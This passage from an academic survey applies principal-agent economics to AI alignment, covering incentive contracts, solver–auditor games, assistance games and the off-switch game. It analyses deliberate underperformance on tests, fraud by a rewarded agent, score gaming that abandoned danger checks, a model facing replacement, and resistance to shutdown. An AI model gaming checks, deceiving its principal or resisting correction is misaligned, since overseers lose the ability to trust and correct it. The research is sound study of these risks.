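A designer who writes an agent's objective doesn't have to work around existing interests, as an employer does, and has no reason to build a search program whose objective favors cursory searches. Any remaining misalignment comes from what the designer failed to specify.

Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it doesn't say what to do in every circumstance, perhaps because the parties couldn't foresee them all or because no court could check what happened. Almost all contracts between people are incomplete, and so are reward functions. If a customer pays a human mover by the box and says nothing about the vase in the way, the mover still walks around it, knowing that breaking it is rude, that the customer will object, and that a court may read a duty of care into the agreement. A robot rewarded by the box has the same incomplete contract, but law and custom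 won't fill the gaps unless someone designs the robot to take them into account.

One response is to build machines that fill in the missing terms as people do, by working out what a community would take an instruction to imply. This looks more feasible now that language models have been trained on so much text about law and manners. But a machine could work out the implied terms without having the mover's reason to respect them.

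Better bonuses don't solve the problem of gaps and can make it worse, because an agent rewarded strongly for what the principal can measure neglects the rest. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his work moved from models of pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks, in firms that rely heavily on instruments other than money.

### Agents that arrive with objectives

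The contrast with employees assumes that the principal, or someone on her side, wrote the agent's objective. This is false for the shop owner, whose agent belongs to another company. Pay-per-token pricing, where a customer pays for each fragment of text a model produces, is a real example. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) notes that this pricing creates a moral hazard over which model the provider uses, and that researchers have designed contracts to remove the hazard.

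It may also be false for an agent that the principal trained herself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economic model to systems in which one language model delegates tasks to others. The supervisor doesn't see everything its subordinates have read, and nobody can easily tell from a model's weights what the model will do. Rauba and colleagues argue that the subordinates may also have goals that nobody gave them. Their evidence comes largely from simulations, including some in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced.

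Hidden action differs from *hidden information*, where the agent knows something about itself that the principal doesn't before it gets the job. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test to get access to a resource. Monitoring and payment by results can help with hidden action, but hidden information calls for tests that distinguish a well-aligned agent from one that only looks aligned.

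Even if trained agents do have objectives, a principal may not know enough about them to set a payment. The shop owner could calculate her bonus because she knew that a thorough search cost the agent 2. If it really cost 3, an agent offered a bonus of 4 would still run the cursory search and collect the bonus whenever that search happened to succeed. She would net 2.4, less than if she had offered no bonus. Nobody knows the corresponding cost for a language model, or whether one exists.

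### Do agency models predict AI risk?

The economist Robin Hanson used this theory to criticise a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want and some come to seek influence. Hanson read it as an agency problem with enormous rents, where people lose so much to their agents that they end up worse off than before. Economists' models don't usually produce rents that large, so he took the models as strong evidence against the scenario.

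Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough. In the shop example, the bonus makes the owner 1.4 better off and gives the agent 1.6. Both gain, but if the agent keeps its earnings, its share of their combined wealth grows. Christiano worries that machines would eventually hold most of the influence over the future, and that a conflict could then leave people worse off in absolute terms. Agency models estimate how large the rents are, but they don't cover what an agent later does with them. Rents for AI agents could be larger or smaller, since harder monitoring raises them while competition lowers them, and competition could be strong because AI agents are easy to copy.

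The models are even less informative about accidents. They nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose that, unknown to the shop owner, the agent can invent a supplier convincing enough to earn the bonus every time, at a cost of 0.5. It expects 3.5 from the fraud and 1.6 from an honest search, so it commits the fraud, and the owner loses her deposit. Without the bonus, it would have had no reason to commit fraud. This case is easy to model, but the conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the owner doesn't know the fraud is possible. People disagree about whether designers will overlook such actions, and the model can't resolve that disagreement.

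Economists have also rarely studied principals who are less capable than their agents, and they usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. One reply is that people would stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to a contract. A shop owner can drop a bad supplier this way, but it seems harder to drop a system that can already resist being switched off. Hanson is right that the literature contains few catastrophes, but this is weak evidence against one, because the literature mostly leaves out the conditions that people who worry about catastrophe have in mind.

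### Learning what to pay

Most contract models cover a single decision, but an artificial agent may make thousands in a row. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues extended the model to sequences of decisions in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At each step, the principal offers a payment for each possible outcome, the agent sees the offer and acts, and the outcome leads to the next situation. Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy given the principal's payments and finding the principal's best payments given how the agent responds. They proved that in a task with T steps, the algorithm settles after at most T + 1 rounds, because each round finds the right behaviour for one step further back from the end. The result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which neither side could do better by changing its own policy from any point onward.

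Small errors in a payment can cost the principal a lot. If the shop owner offers 3.9 instead of 4, the agent switches to the cursory search and she nets 2.44 instead of 5.4. Ivanov and colleagues suggest paying slightly more than the calculated minimum, which they call nudging. On randomly generated decision trees, their learned payments came within 1–2% of the best possible result without nudging, but they found nudging necessary on a small version of their main test.

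The main test was the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and a coin of the other colour 0.2, so both do best if they leave each other's coins alone, but selfish learners don't. A principal that learned to pay them raised their combined reward to the level that fully cooperative agents reach, with payments of just over 30% of that total. New agents, trained from scratch under these payments, followed the principal's recommendations in about 80–90% of situations. Spending the same budget as a flat percentage of the combined reward worked much less well. The principal could see the agents' actions, and while learning what to pay, it also had access to their estimates of how good each action was. A customer of another company's agent wouldn't have those estimates. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations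 of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a principal who has to learn while the agent is learning too. The principal first estimates which payments change the agent's behaviour and then uses them. If the agent explores enough and learns reasonably well, the average loss compared with the best combined result shrinks towards zero.

### Paying the auditor as well

Somebody has to check the results that payments depend on, and the checker needs a reason to do it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to inspect the answers. The solver gains Ω from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive guess, and loses D if the auditor catches it. The auditor gets a reward c for a catch, pays f for a false alarm, and pays k for every audit. At the only equilibrium, the probabilities are

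P(aligned) = (c − k)/(c + f) and P(audit) = Ω/D.

The solver's penalty, D, does not appear in the first formula, so raising it doesn't make the solver behave better at equilibrium. It only makes the auditor inspect less often. With Ω = 1 and D = 4, the auditor inspects a quarter of the answers, and doubling D halves that. Raising the auditor's reward, c, does improve the solver's behavior. With c = 3, k = 1 and f = 1, the solver is aligned half the time, and raising c to 7 increases that to three quarters.

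Learning agents don't generally settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one as a solver and one as an auditor. The solver could write a program or abstain, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug or abstain. After each round of training, a controller chose among eight reward schemes, favouring those that had recently produced good results for the principal. Over 80 rounds, the solver's wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all samples. The share stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or when the solver was trained alone.

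Each method had only one training run, and the improvement carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks. There, the solver gave fewer wrong answers than its rivals but abstained so often that the principal's score was lower than with the untrained models. The principal's scoring table helps explain this. It gave 0.5 for a wrong answer that the auditor caught and only 0.1 for an abstention, so a cautious solver could score lower than a careless one with a good auditor.

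### When exaggerating preferences helps

In human employment, a bonus comes out of the principal's pocket. A training reward is just a number, so it would seem that she can pass on her exact utility and get the best result. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, show why this fails for language models. Developers usually adjust a model to maximise reward minus β times a penalty for straying from the original model's outputs. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it also acts as an objective of the agent's own, because it favours carrying on as before. The adjusted model gives response y with probability proportional to

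(original probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Wang and colleagues describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2. With β = 1 and her true values as rewards, the model gives the neutral response 23% of the time, and her expected utility is 1.23. With exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3, it gives the neutral response 69% of the time, and her expected utility rises to 1.69. The exaggeration offsets the original model's bias, much as a large α offsets a commission.

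Unlimited exaggeration would push the model into strange text that scores well but reads badly, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward at a bound B. They treat the choice of reward as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. They prove that the best reward gives B to every response whose utility to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the user's expected utility from the resulting model. Raising one response's reward takes probability from all the others, which helps the user exactly when that response is better than her current average. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, which falls between the two responses' utilities, so 0 and 3 are already the best rewards.

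In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues used a smoothed version of this rule to steer responses without retraining the models. This gave the highest average reward in every setting, though some gains were small, such as 3.33 against 3.23 for the unmodified reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the responses as good or better about two thirds of the time, but this overstates the advantage because it counts ties as successes. The "true" utility in these tests was also a learned score, so the rule would exaggerate any mistakes in it.

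### Do language models respond to incentives?

A payment affects an agent only if the agent's choices depend on it. Su argues that this rules out paying a language model with promises in a prompt. An incentive must be something the principal can set, depend on verified results, and change what the agent can do or what it scores. Su suggests paying long-running personal agents in computing time, memory and permissions. In 240 test runs with two models and 60 tasks, wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

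But this isn't evidence that the models worked harder for a reward, because more computing time would help an agent with no interest in rewards. In Su's simulations, earned resources did reduce cheating, but Su had programmed the agents to respond to them.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested responses to payoffs more directly, using Holmström's theory of teams. In that theory, each member bears the full cost of their effort but gets only a share of the benefit. In the test, an agent can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or give that up and pay a fee k to uncover a hidden danger in a partner's task. Uncovering the danger is worth 1 to the team, and the agent gets a share α of that. The agent therefore gains from helping only if α exceeds 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, it needs more than 45% of the benefit, even though the team as a whole gains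 1 at a total cost of 0.45.

Across nine levels of the fee, three models switched between not helping and helping close to the predicted threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra were nearly as precise near the threshold. But Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where it lost more than it gained by helping, and Opus in 46%, although both answered questions about the payoffs perfectly. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

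Fable's behaviour changed with the setting, which makes it hard to conclude that these models care about their partners. When two copies of Fable played the full game, with no script for the partner, they helped 56% of the time when helping was free and 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. A principal who set payments from the first test would have badly misjudged Fable's behaviour in the second. Malenfant's results don't conflict with Su's null result, because Malenfant measured which of two actions a model picked and Su measured how well it did a task.

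Malenfant then tried rewarding results. An automatic procedure rewrote the prompts of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game's score. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which agents paid to uncover dangers fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the standard version of the game, the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and the new prompts told agents to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original prompts, the same model succeeded 89% of the time in the first of these versions and 100% in the second.

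A principal who saw only the success rate would have paid the full bonus for this. Malenfant's remedy uses more information about the action, in the spirit of Holmstrom's 1979 result. It replays each game with the danger in different places but everything the agent can see unchanged, and gives credit for uncovering the danger only if doing so improved the result every time. With prompts developed this way, all five models he tested kept paying to uncover dangers even when he changed the pattern, though the smaller ones often failed to act on the warnings.

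## How can an agent serve a utility function it does not know?

In an assistance game, the agent's objective is the principal's utility, u_P, which the agent doesn't know at the start and has to learn while it works. By contrast, a designer who puts u_P into the agent's objective directly, as the whole of it or as an added term, has to write u_P down first, and a principal who pays for results has to say which results count.

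Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined this game in 2016 and called it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Two years earlier, Fern and colleagues had described an assistant that infers a person's hidden goal, but they modelled the person as part of the environment, so she couldn't adapt her behaviour to the assistant. In CIRL she is a player and can plan around what the robot will do.

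### The parts of the game

The two players are a human and a robot, and the game has these components:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and pair of actions.
- Θ, the set of values θ can take, each of which describes preferences the human might have.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward for a pair of actions in state s when her preferences are θ.
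- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

Chance draws the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, they see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and earn the same reward R. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so it can't use them to infer θ.

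The rules of this game don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn. The robot learns because its score is her reward, and it can choose better actions if it knows more about θ. She teaches because her reward depends partly on what the robot does. Suppose the robot will bring her a drink every morning for a month, the right drink is worth 10 points to her, and the robot currently believes she wants coffee. If she wants tea, an awkward demonstration that loses her 1 point on the first day can earn her 10 points every day afterwards.

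The principal can also be frank with a robot that shares her reward. A traveller might not tell a booking program that earns commission how badly she wants a flight, because the program could use the information against her. A robot with no objective except hers has no reason to do that. *AssistanceZero* (2025) adds that, in theory, assistance games remove the assistant's incentives to deceive.

The designer still has to supply Θ and P₀, and a robot can't learn preferences that Θ leaves out. One source for P₀ is the state of the world. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, points out that people have arranged the places they live in partly to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that somebody has been walking around it. This evidence is most useful for learning what a robot should leave alone, which people tend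 to forget to mention. But a robot that maximised a reward inferred this way would be biased towards leaving everything as it was. Shah therefore uses the inference as a starting belief in an assistance game, where the human's later behaviour can correct it.

### What the robot has to remember

Games in which two players see different things are usually very hard to solve. Each player's best action depends on what the other has seen, and therefore also on what the other thinks the first has seen. General methods for such games take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

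Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the two-player game into a problem for one decision maker. This decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below a half, and otherwise make paperclips". The human applies the rule to θ, which only she knows. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, so the best coordinator does as well as the best pair.

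The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The full state here is the world state and θ. With 100 world states and 20 possible values of θ, the POMDP has 2,000 states, however long the game lasts. In a general two-player game, the hidden part would also include everything each player had seen, which grows with every step.

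In any POMDP, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state retains all the information from the past that is useful for choosing actions. The coordinator sees exactly what the robot sees, so this distribution is the robot's belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend on those and θ. For example, the robot can discard its record of which mornings the human drank tea, as long as it keeps the probabilities it calculated from them.

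The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose it gives tea a 40% chance and coffee 60%, and then she fills the kettle. If people who want tea do this 90% of the time and people who want coffee do it 30% of the time, the chance of tea rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or two thirds. The 90% and 30% come from a model of how she acts. If she starts filling the kettle to send the robot a message, those figures change, and so does the probability the robot should assign to tea.

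The reduction can require a lot of computation because the coordinator chooses among rules instead of single actions. With three human actions and 20 values of θ, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a way to avoid most of this computation. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the game begins. The 2016 paper acknowledges that nobody can program a person to follow her half of such an agreement, so the optimal pair of policies is a standard to compare real behaviour with.

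### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a game in which a human and a robot each act once. The human makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot does best by acting as if θ equaled its average under the robot's belief. Without any information, that average is 1/2. Ninety items of one kind are then worth 45, and 50 of each kind are worth 50 in total, so the robot makes 50 of each.

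Now suppose the human ignores the robot and does what is best on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 on average. The paperclip case is symmetric, so the robot's expected reward is 67.5. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2, so the robot would respond by making 50 of each.

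A human who anticipates these responses is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The mixed option beats the staples when

92(1 − θ) < 51, that is, when θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and it beats the paperclips when θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these thresholds, she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each only 1. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn, and the robot's output rises in value from 45.9 to 50.

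The robot has no reason to change its policy in reply. From two staples, the robot now infers that θ is between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.223, so 90 staples are worth about 69.95. From one of each, it still infers an average of 1/2. The two policies are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium. The robot's expected reward is (82/92) × 69.95 + (10/92) × 50, or about 67.8.

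| What the robot learns from her choice | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Which third of the range θ is in | 66.67 |
| Which half θ is in | 67.5 |
| Which side of 41/92 and 51/92 θ is on | 67.7776 |
| The exact value of θ | 67.7778 |

Teaching adds only 0.28, but that is nearly all the improvement that was still possible. The robot has three actions, and it can infer almost perfectly which one to take from the human's three choices. If she divided the range of θ into equal thirds, her choices would carry more information about θ, but the robot would earn less than when she ignores the robot, because it would make 50 of each kind for many values of θ where 90 of one kind would be better. Teaching in an assistance game is useful only to the extent that it improves the robot's actions, unlike in models where a teacher just tries to make a learner's beliefs accurate.

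### Demonstrations that teach

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people do a task as well as they can. In the paperclip game, this assumption fails once the human understands how the robot will use her demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption.

They measured how much this matters in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid while it learns, and then the robot starts from a random square and collects reward on its own. The reward on each square depends on how close it is to 3 or 10 fixed points. Each point has a weight between −1 and 1, and these weights make up θ. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best square and stays there, which teaches the robot where that square is but little else. An instructive demonstration also visits other good squares.

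Computing the ideal lesson exactly would be too slow, so they used an approximation that picks the path τ with the highest

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) adds up the features of the squares on the path, where a square's features are its closeness to each fixed point, and φ_θ is the expected total for a robot that knew θ. The first part of the formula is the reward from the demonstration itself. The second penalises a path that would mislead the robot about her preferences, and η sets the balance between the two.

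They sampled 500 sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. According to figures in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, instructive demonstrations reduced average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 features, however, the distance between the robot's estimated reward and the true one fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. As in the paperclip game, the instructive demonstrations improved the robot's decisions much more than its overall knowledge.

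The human in this experiment was simulated by a program that knew how the robot would learn from the path, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help but doesn't measure how well people teach. A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, it often can't tell different preferences apart because the same path would be perfect for many of them.

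### Reading between the lines

The robot can also adapt to the human, by allowing for the fact that she is teaching. Listeners make a similar allowance for what a speaker chose not to say. If a friend says that she ate some of the cake, her listener infers that she left some, because otherwise she would have said "all". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a human *pedagogic* if she considers how her actions will affect the robot's belief, and a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does.

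The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the end of the task. They also let the human make mistakes. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how well the team can expect to do after that action and β measures her reliability. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the best action.

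In one test in a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, and soup needs puréed tomatoes, which only the robot can make. On her second turn, the human waits. A robot that interprets her literally, as if she thought it already knew the recipe, learns too little from this to change its belief. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have used that turn to add spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. The human takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic one finishes the right meal.

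With four possible recipes and β = 5 (a higher β means a more reliable human), the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24% respectively. Even a perfectly rational human succeeded only 71% of the time with the standard approach. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, which is the best case for a pragmatic robot.

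Even if the human's and robot's policies are best responses to each other, that isn't enough to settle what an action means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button can mean the blue object or, less naturally, the red one, and either convention works equally well if both players use it. If they use different conventions, the robot always brings the wrong object. In another equilibrium, the robot ignores the buttons, so the human has no reason to press the right one. They then succeed only half the time, but neither can do better by changing alone. Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that policies in an assistance game can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair would. People often settle on whichever convention stands out, but a robot has to find the same one as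 the human.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

A literal robot can fail even when it has only two goals to tell apart and the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building game. The players are making one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places the third block and the robot the fourth. The team earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

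Suppose the human wants the low shape. Her best move is to place a block at the side. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, so it reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If its prior probability for the low shape was b, Bayes' rule gives

b/(b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

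With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had placed her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have finished it by placing a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, she has no action that stops the robot from completing the wrong shape.

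The robot has trouble inferring the human's goal when her best action for one goal is also among the best actions for another. If the true goal has k best actions and its rival has m, where m is at least k, an action that is best for both can raise the true goal's probability from b to at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. Assuming that the human is more rational doesn't raise the limit, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. When k and m are equal and the two goals share all their best actions, the robot learns nothing about which goal is hers.

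One round of best responses removes the ceiling in this game. The human works out what to do with a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes, and the pragmatic robot then interprets her actions assuming she did this. Suppose b = 0.2 and the literal robot chooses its actions by the exp(βQ) rule with β = 1. If she places a block at the side, the literal robot is unsure of her goal and places a block on top 66% of the time. If she places a block on top, it is sure of her goal and places a block at the side 88% of the time.

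| What she wants | Expected score if she places at the side | Expected score if she places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape should therefore start on top, where the literal robot is less likely to make a mistake, so only someone who wants the low shape should start at the side. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side concludes that the person wants the low shape, whatever its prior was, and finishes the shape correctly. This signal requires no extra work, because the tall shape can be built in either order.

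Her choice is informative only because the literal robot is imagined to make mistakes. If it never erred, someone who wanted the tall shape would get it whichever way she started, so her choice would convey nothing. The smaller the chance of a mistake, the less she gains by choosing one start over the other. At β = 5, her advantage from starting on top falls from 0.44 points to 0.07, which a real person might not notice. The proof assumes a perfectly rational human who exploits even the smallest difference.

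Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of best responses is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium whenever each goal ends up with a distinct set of actions and signalling loses no reward. The calculation takes no longer than it would if the robot knew the goal. The result doesn't cover games in which one action remains best for several goals, and they tested it only on the block example. It also doesn't cover the paperclip game, because the human loses 0.02 in reward by showing that θ is 0.49, and three actions can't distinguish every value of θ. One round happens to reach the equilibrium in that game too.

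A pragmatic robot can also do worse than a literal one if the human isn't teaching. Suppose 20% of people want the low shape, and people who want the tall one start at the side half the time, without thinking about the robot. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right for 80% of people. The pragmatic robot misreads half of those who want the tall shape, so it is right for only 60%. If everybody teaches, the pragmatic robot is right every time, while the literal robot stays at 80%. Lazarski and Fisac argue for the pragmatic robot because it leaves the human more control over the outcome. Someone who learns how it interprets her can always get the shape she wants, but she can't do this with a literal robot that has the wrong prior, however well she understands it. This argument is strongest for a robot that someone uses every day, and much weaker for one that a stranger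 uses once.

### Learning a reward first and acting on it later

A simpler plan is to infer people's reward function and then train a machine to maximise it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version that alignment researchers used to discuss, which would infer the reward function from a huge record of human behaviour such as the internet. CIRL was partly a response to that plan's problems. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, and Shah explained their argument on the podcast TalkRL in 2022.

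In *reward learning*, one module estimates what the human wants and another module acts on that estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both jobs, and the robot can plan its actions around what it expects to learn later. Both approaches can represent uncertainty about what the human wants.

Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three use the same crust. The sensible plan is to make the crust, ask her about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. Suppose the right pie is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, each hour Alice waits subtracts 1, and the crust and filling take an hour each. Guessing the filling immediately gives an expected score of about 3.3. Waiting to learn her preference before starting gives 8, and making the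 crust first gives 9. A reward-learning system can't plan to make the crust and then ask, because its acting module doesn't treat asking a question as an action.

A single policy also leads the robot to ask better questions. A module whose only job is to estimate θ might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house. The answer is part of her reward function, but the robot will probably never need it. An assistance robot asks only if the answer might change what it does. It can also learn without asking. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl while she is still working. A standard inverse reinforcement learning system would watch the whole task once and help the next time.

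The two approaches are equivalent if all the communication happens before any action. Shah says that people often suggest repairing reward learning by alternating between ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting, but that this doesn't work because the robot still doesn't plan, while acting, for what it will learn in the next round. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* gives another reason to keep communicating during a task. People often have to provide rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what information would help the agent.

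This comparison covers how finished systems behave and doesn't dictate how developers should train them. Shah notes that training on human feedback could produce either kind of system. Existing products can fall short in another way. *AssistanceZero* criticises autocomplete tools such as Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, for predicting the user's next actions when an assistant should complement them.

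Reward learning keeps the practical advantage that developers can examine a learned reward before any machine acts on it. It also takes much less computation. An ideal assistance robot has to maintain a probability for every reward function Alice might have and consider how each of its plans would change those probabilities. Shah called this intractable in 2022 but still thought that AI systems should reason this way. Researchers have since worked on approximations for large games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for games that the two players repeat many times.

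## When does an agent serving an uncertain utility accept correction?

A person who reaches for a robot's off switch gives the robot evidence that she doesn't want what it is about to do. A robot that serves her utility but is uncertain what that utility is might therefore have a reason to let her press the switch. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it doesn't resist being corrected, changed or shut down.

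Most objectives give an agent an incentive to resist being switched off, even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This matters because a natural reply to fears about dangerous AI is that somebody would switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting shutdown to be difficult needs more assumptions and evidence than its supporters have given. He counts the off-switch game among the reassuring formal results, but it also depends on strong assumptions.

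### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one robot, one human and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot's score is her utility, and it moves first, with three choices:

- Act without giving her a chance to stop it, for a score of U.
- Wait for her decision, for a score of U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.
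- Switch itself off, for a score of 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the human decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 7.

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, then

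Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so the value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, and Δ therefore can't be negative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. In the example, Δ is 7 − 1 = 6.

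The proof holds even when the robot is confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. But the human's decision has to depend on U. If lightning disabled the robot half the time it waited, regardless of U, waiting in the original example would be worth 0.5, which is less than acting. A robot that treated the human as a random part of its surroundings would never gain by waiting for her, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her as a player with preferences.

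### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε,

which is more than 1 as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. Since tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time, this robot should wait for almost anyone who does better than chance. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, and it should wait only if she errs less than 2% of the time.

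*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general method for such calculations. It models an unreliable human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and it allows her to make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The two kinds affect the robot's choice differently. In the original example, waiting is worth 1 if the human approves everything, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. If she stops everything, waiting is worth 0, so the robot does better by acting.

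Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Their human allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and an action worth 1 about 55% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

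Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

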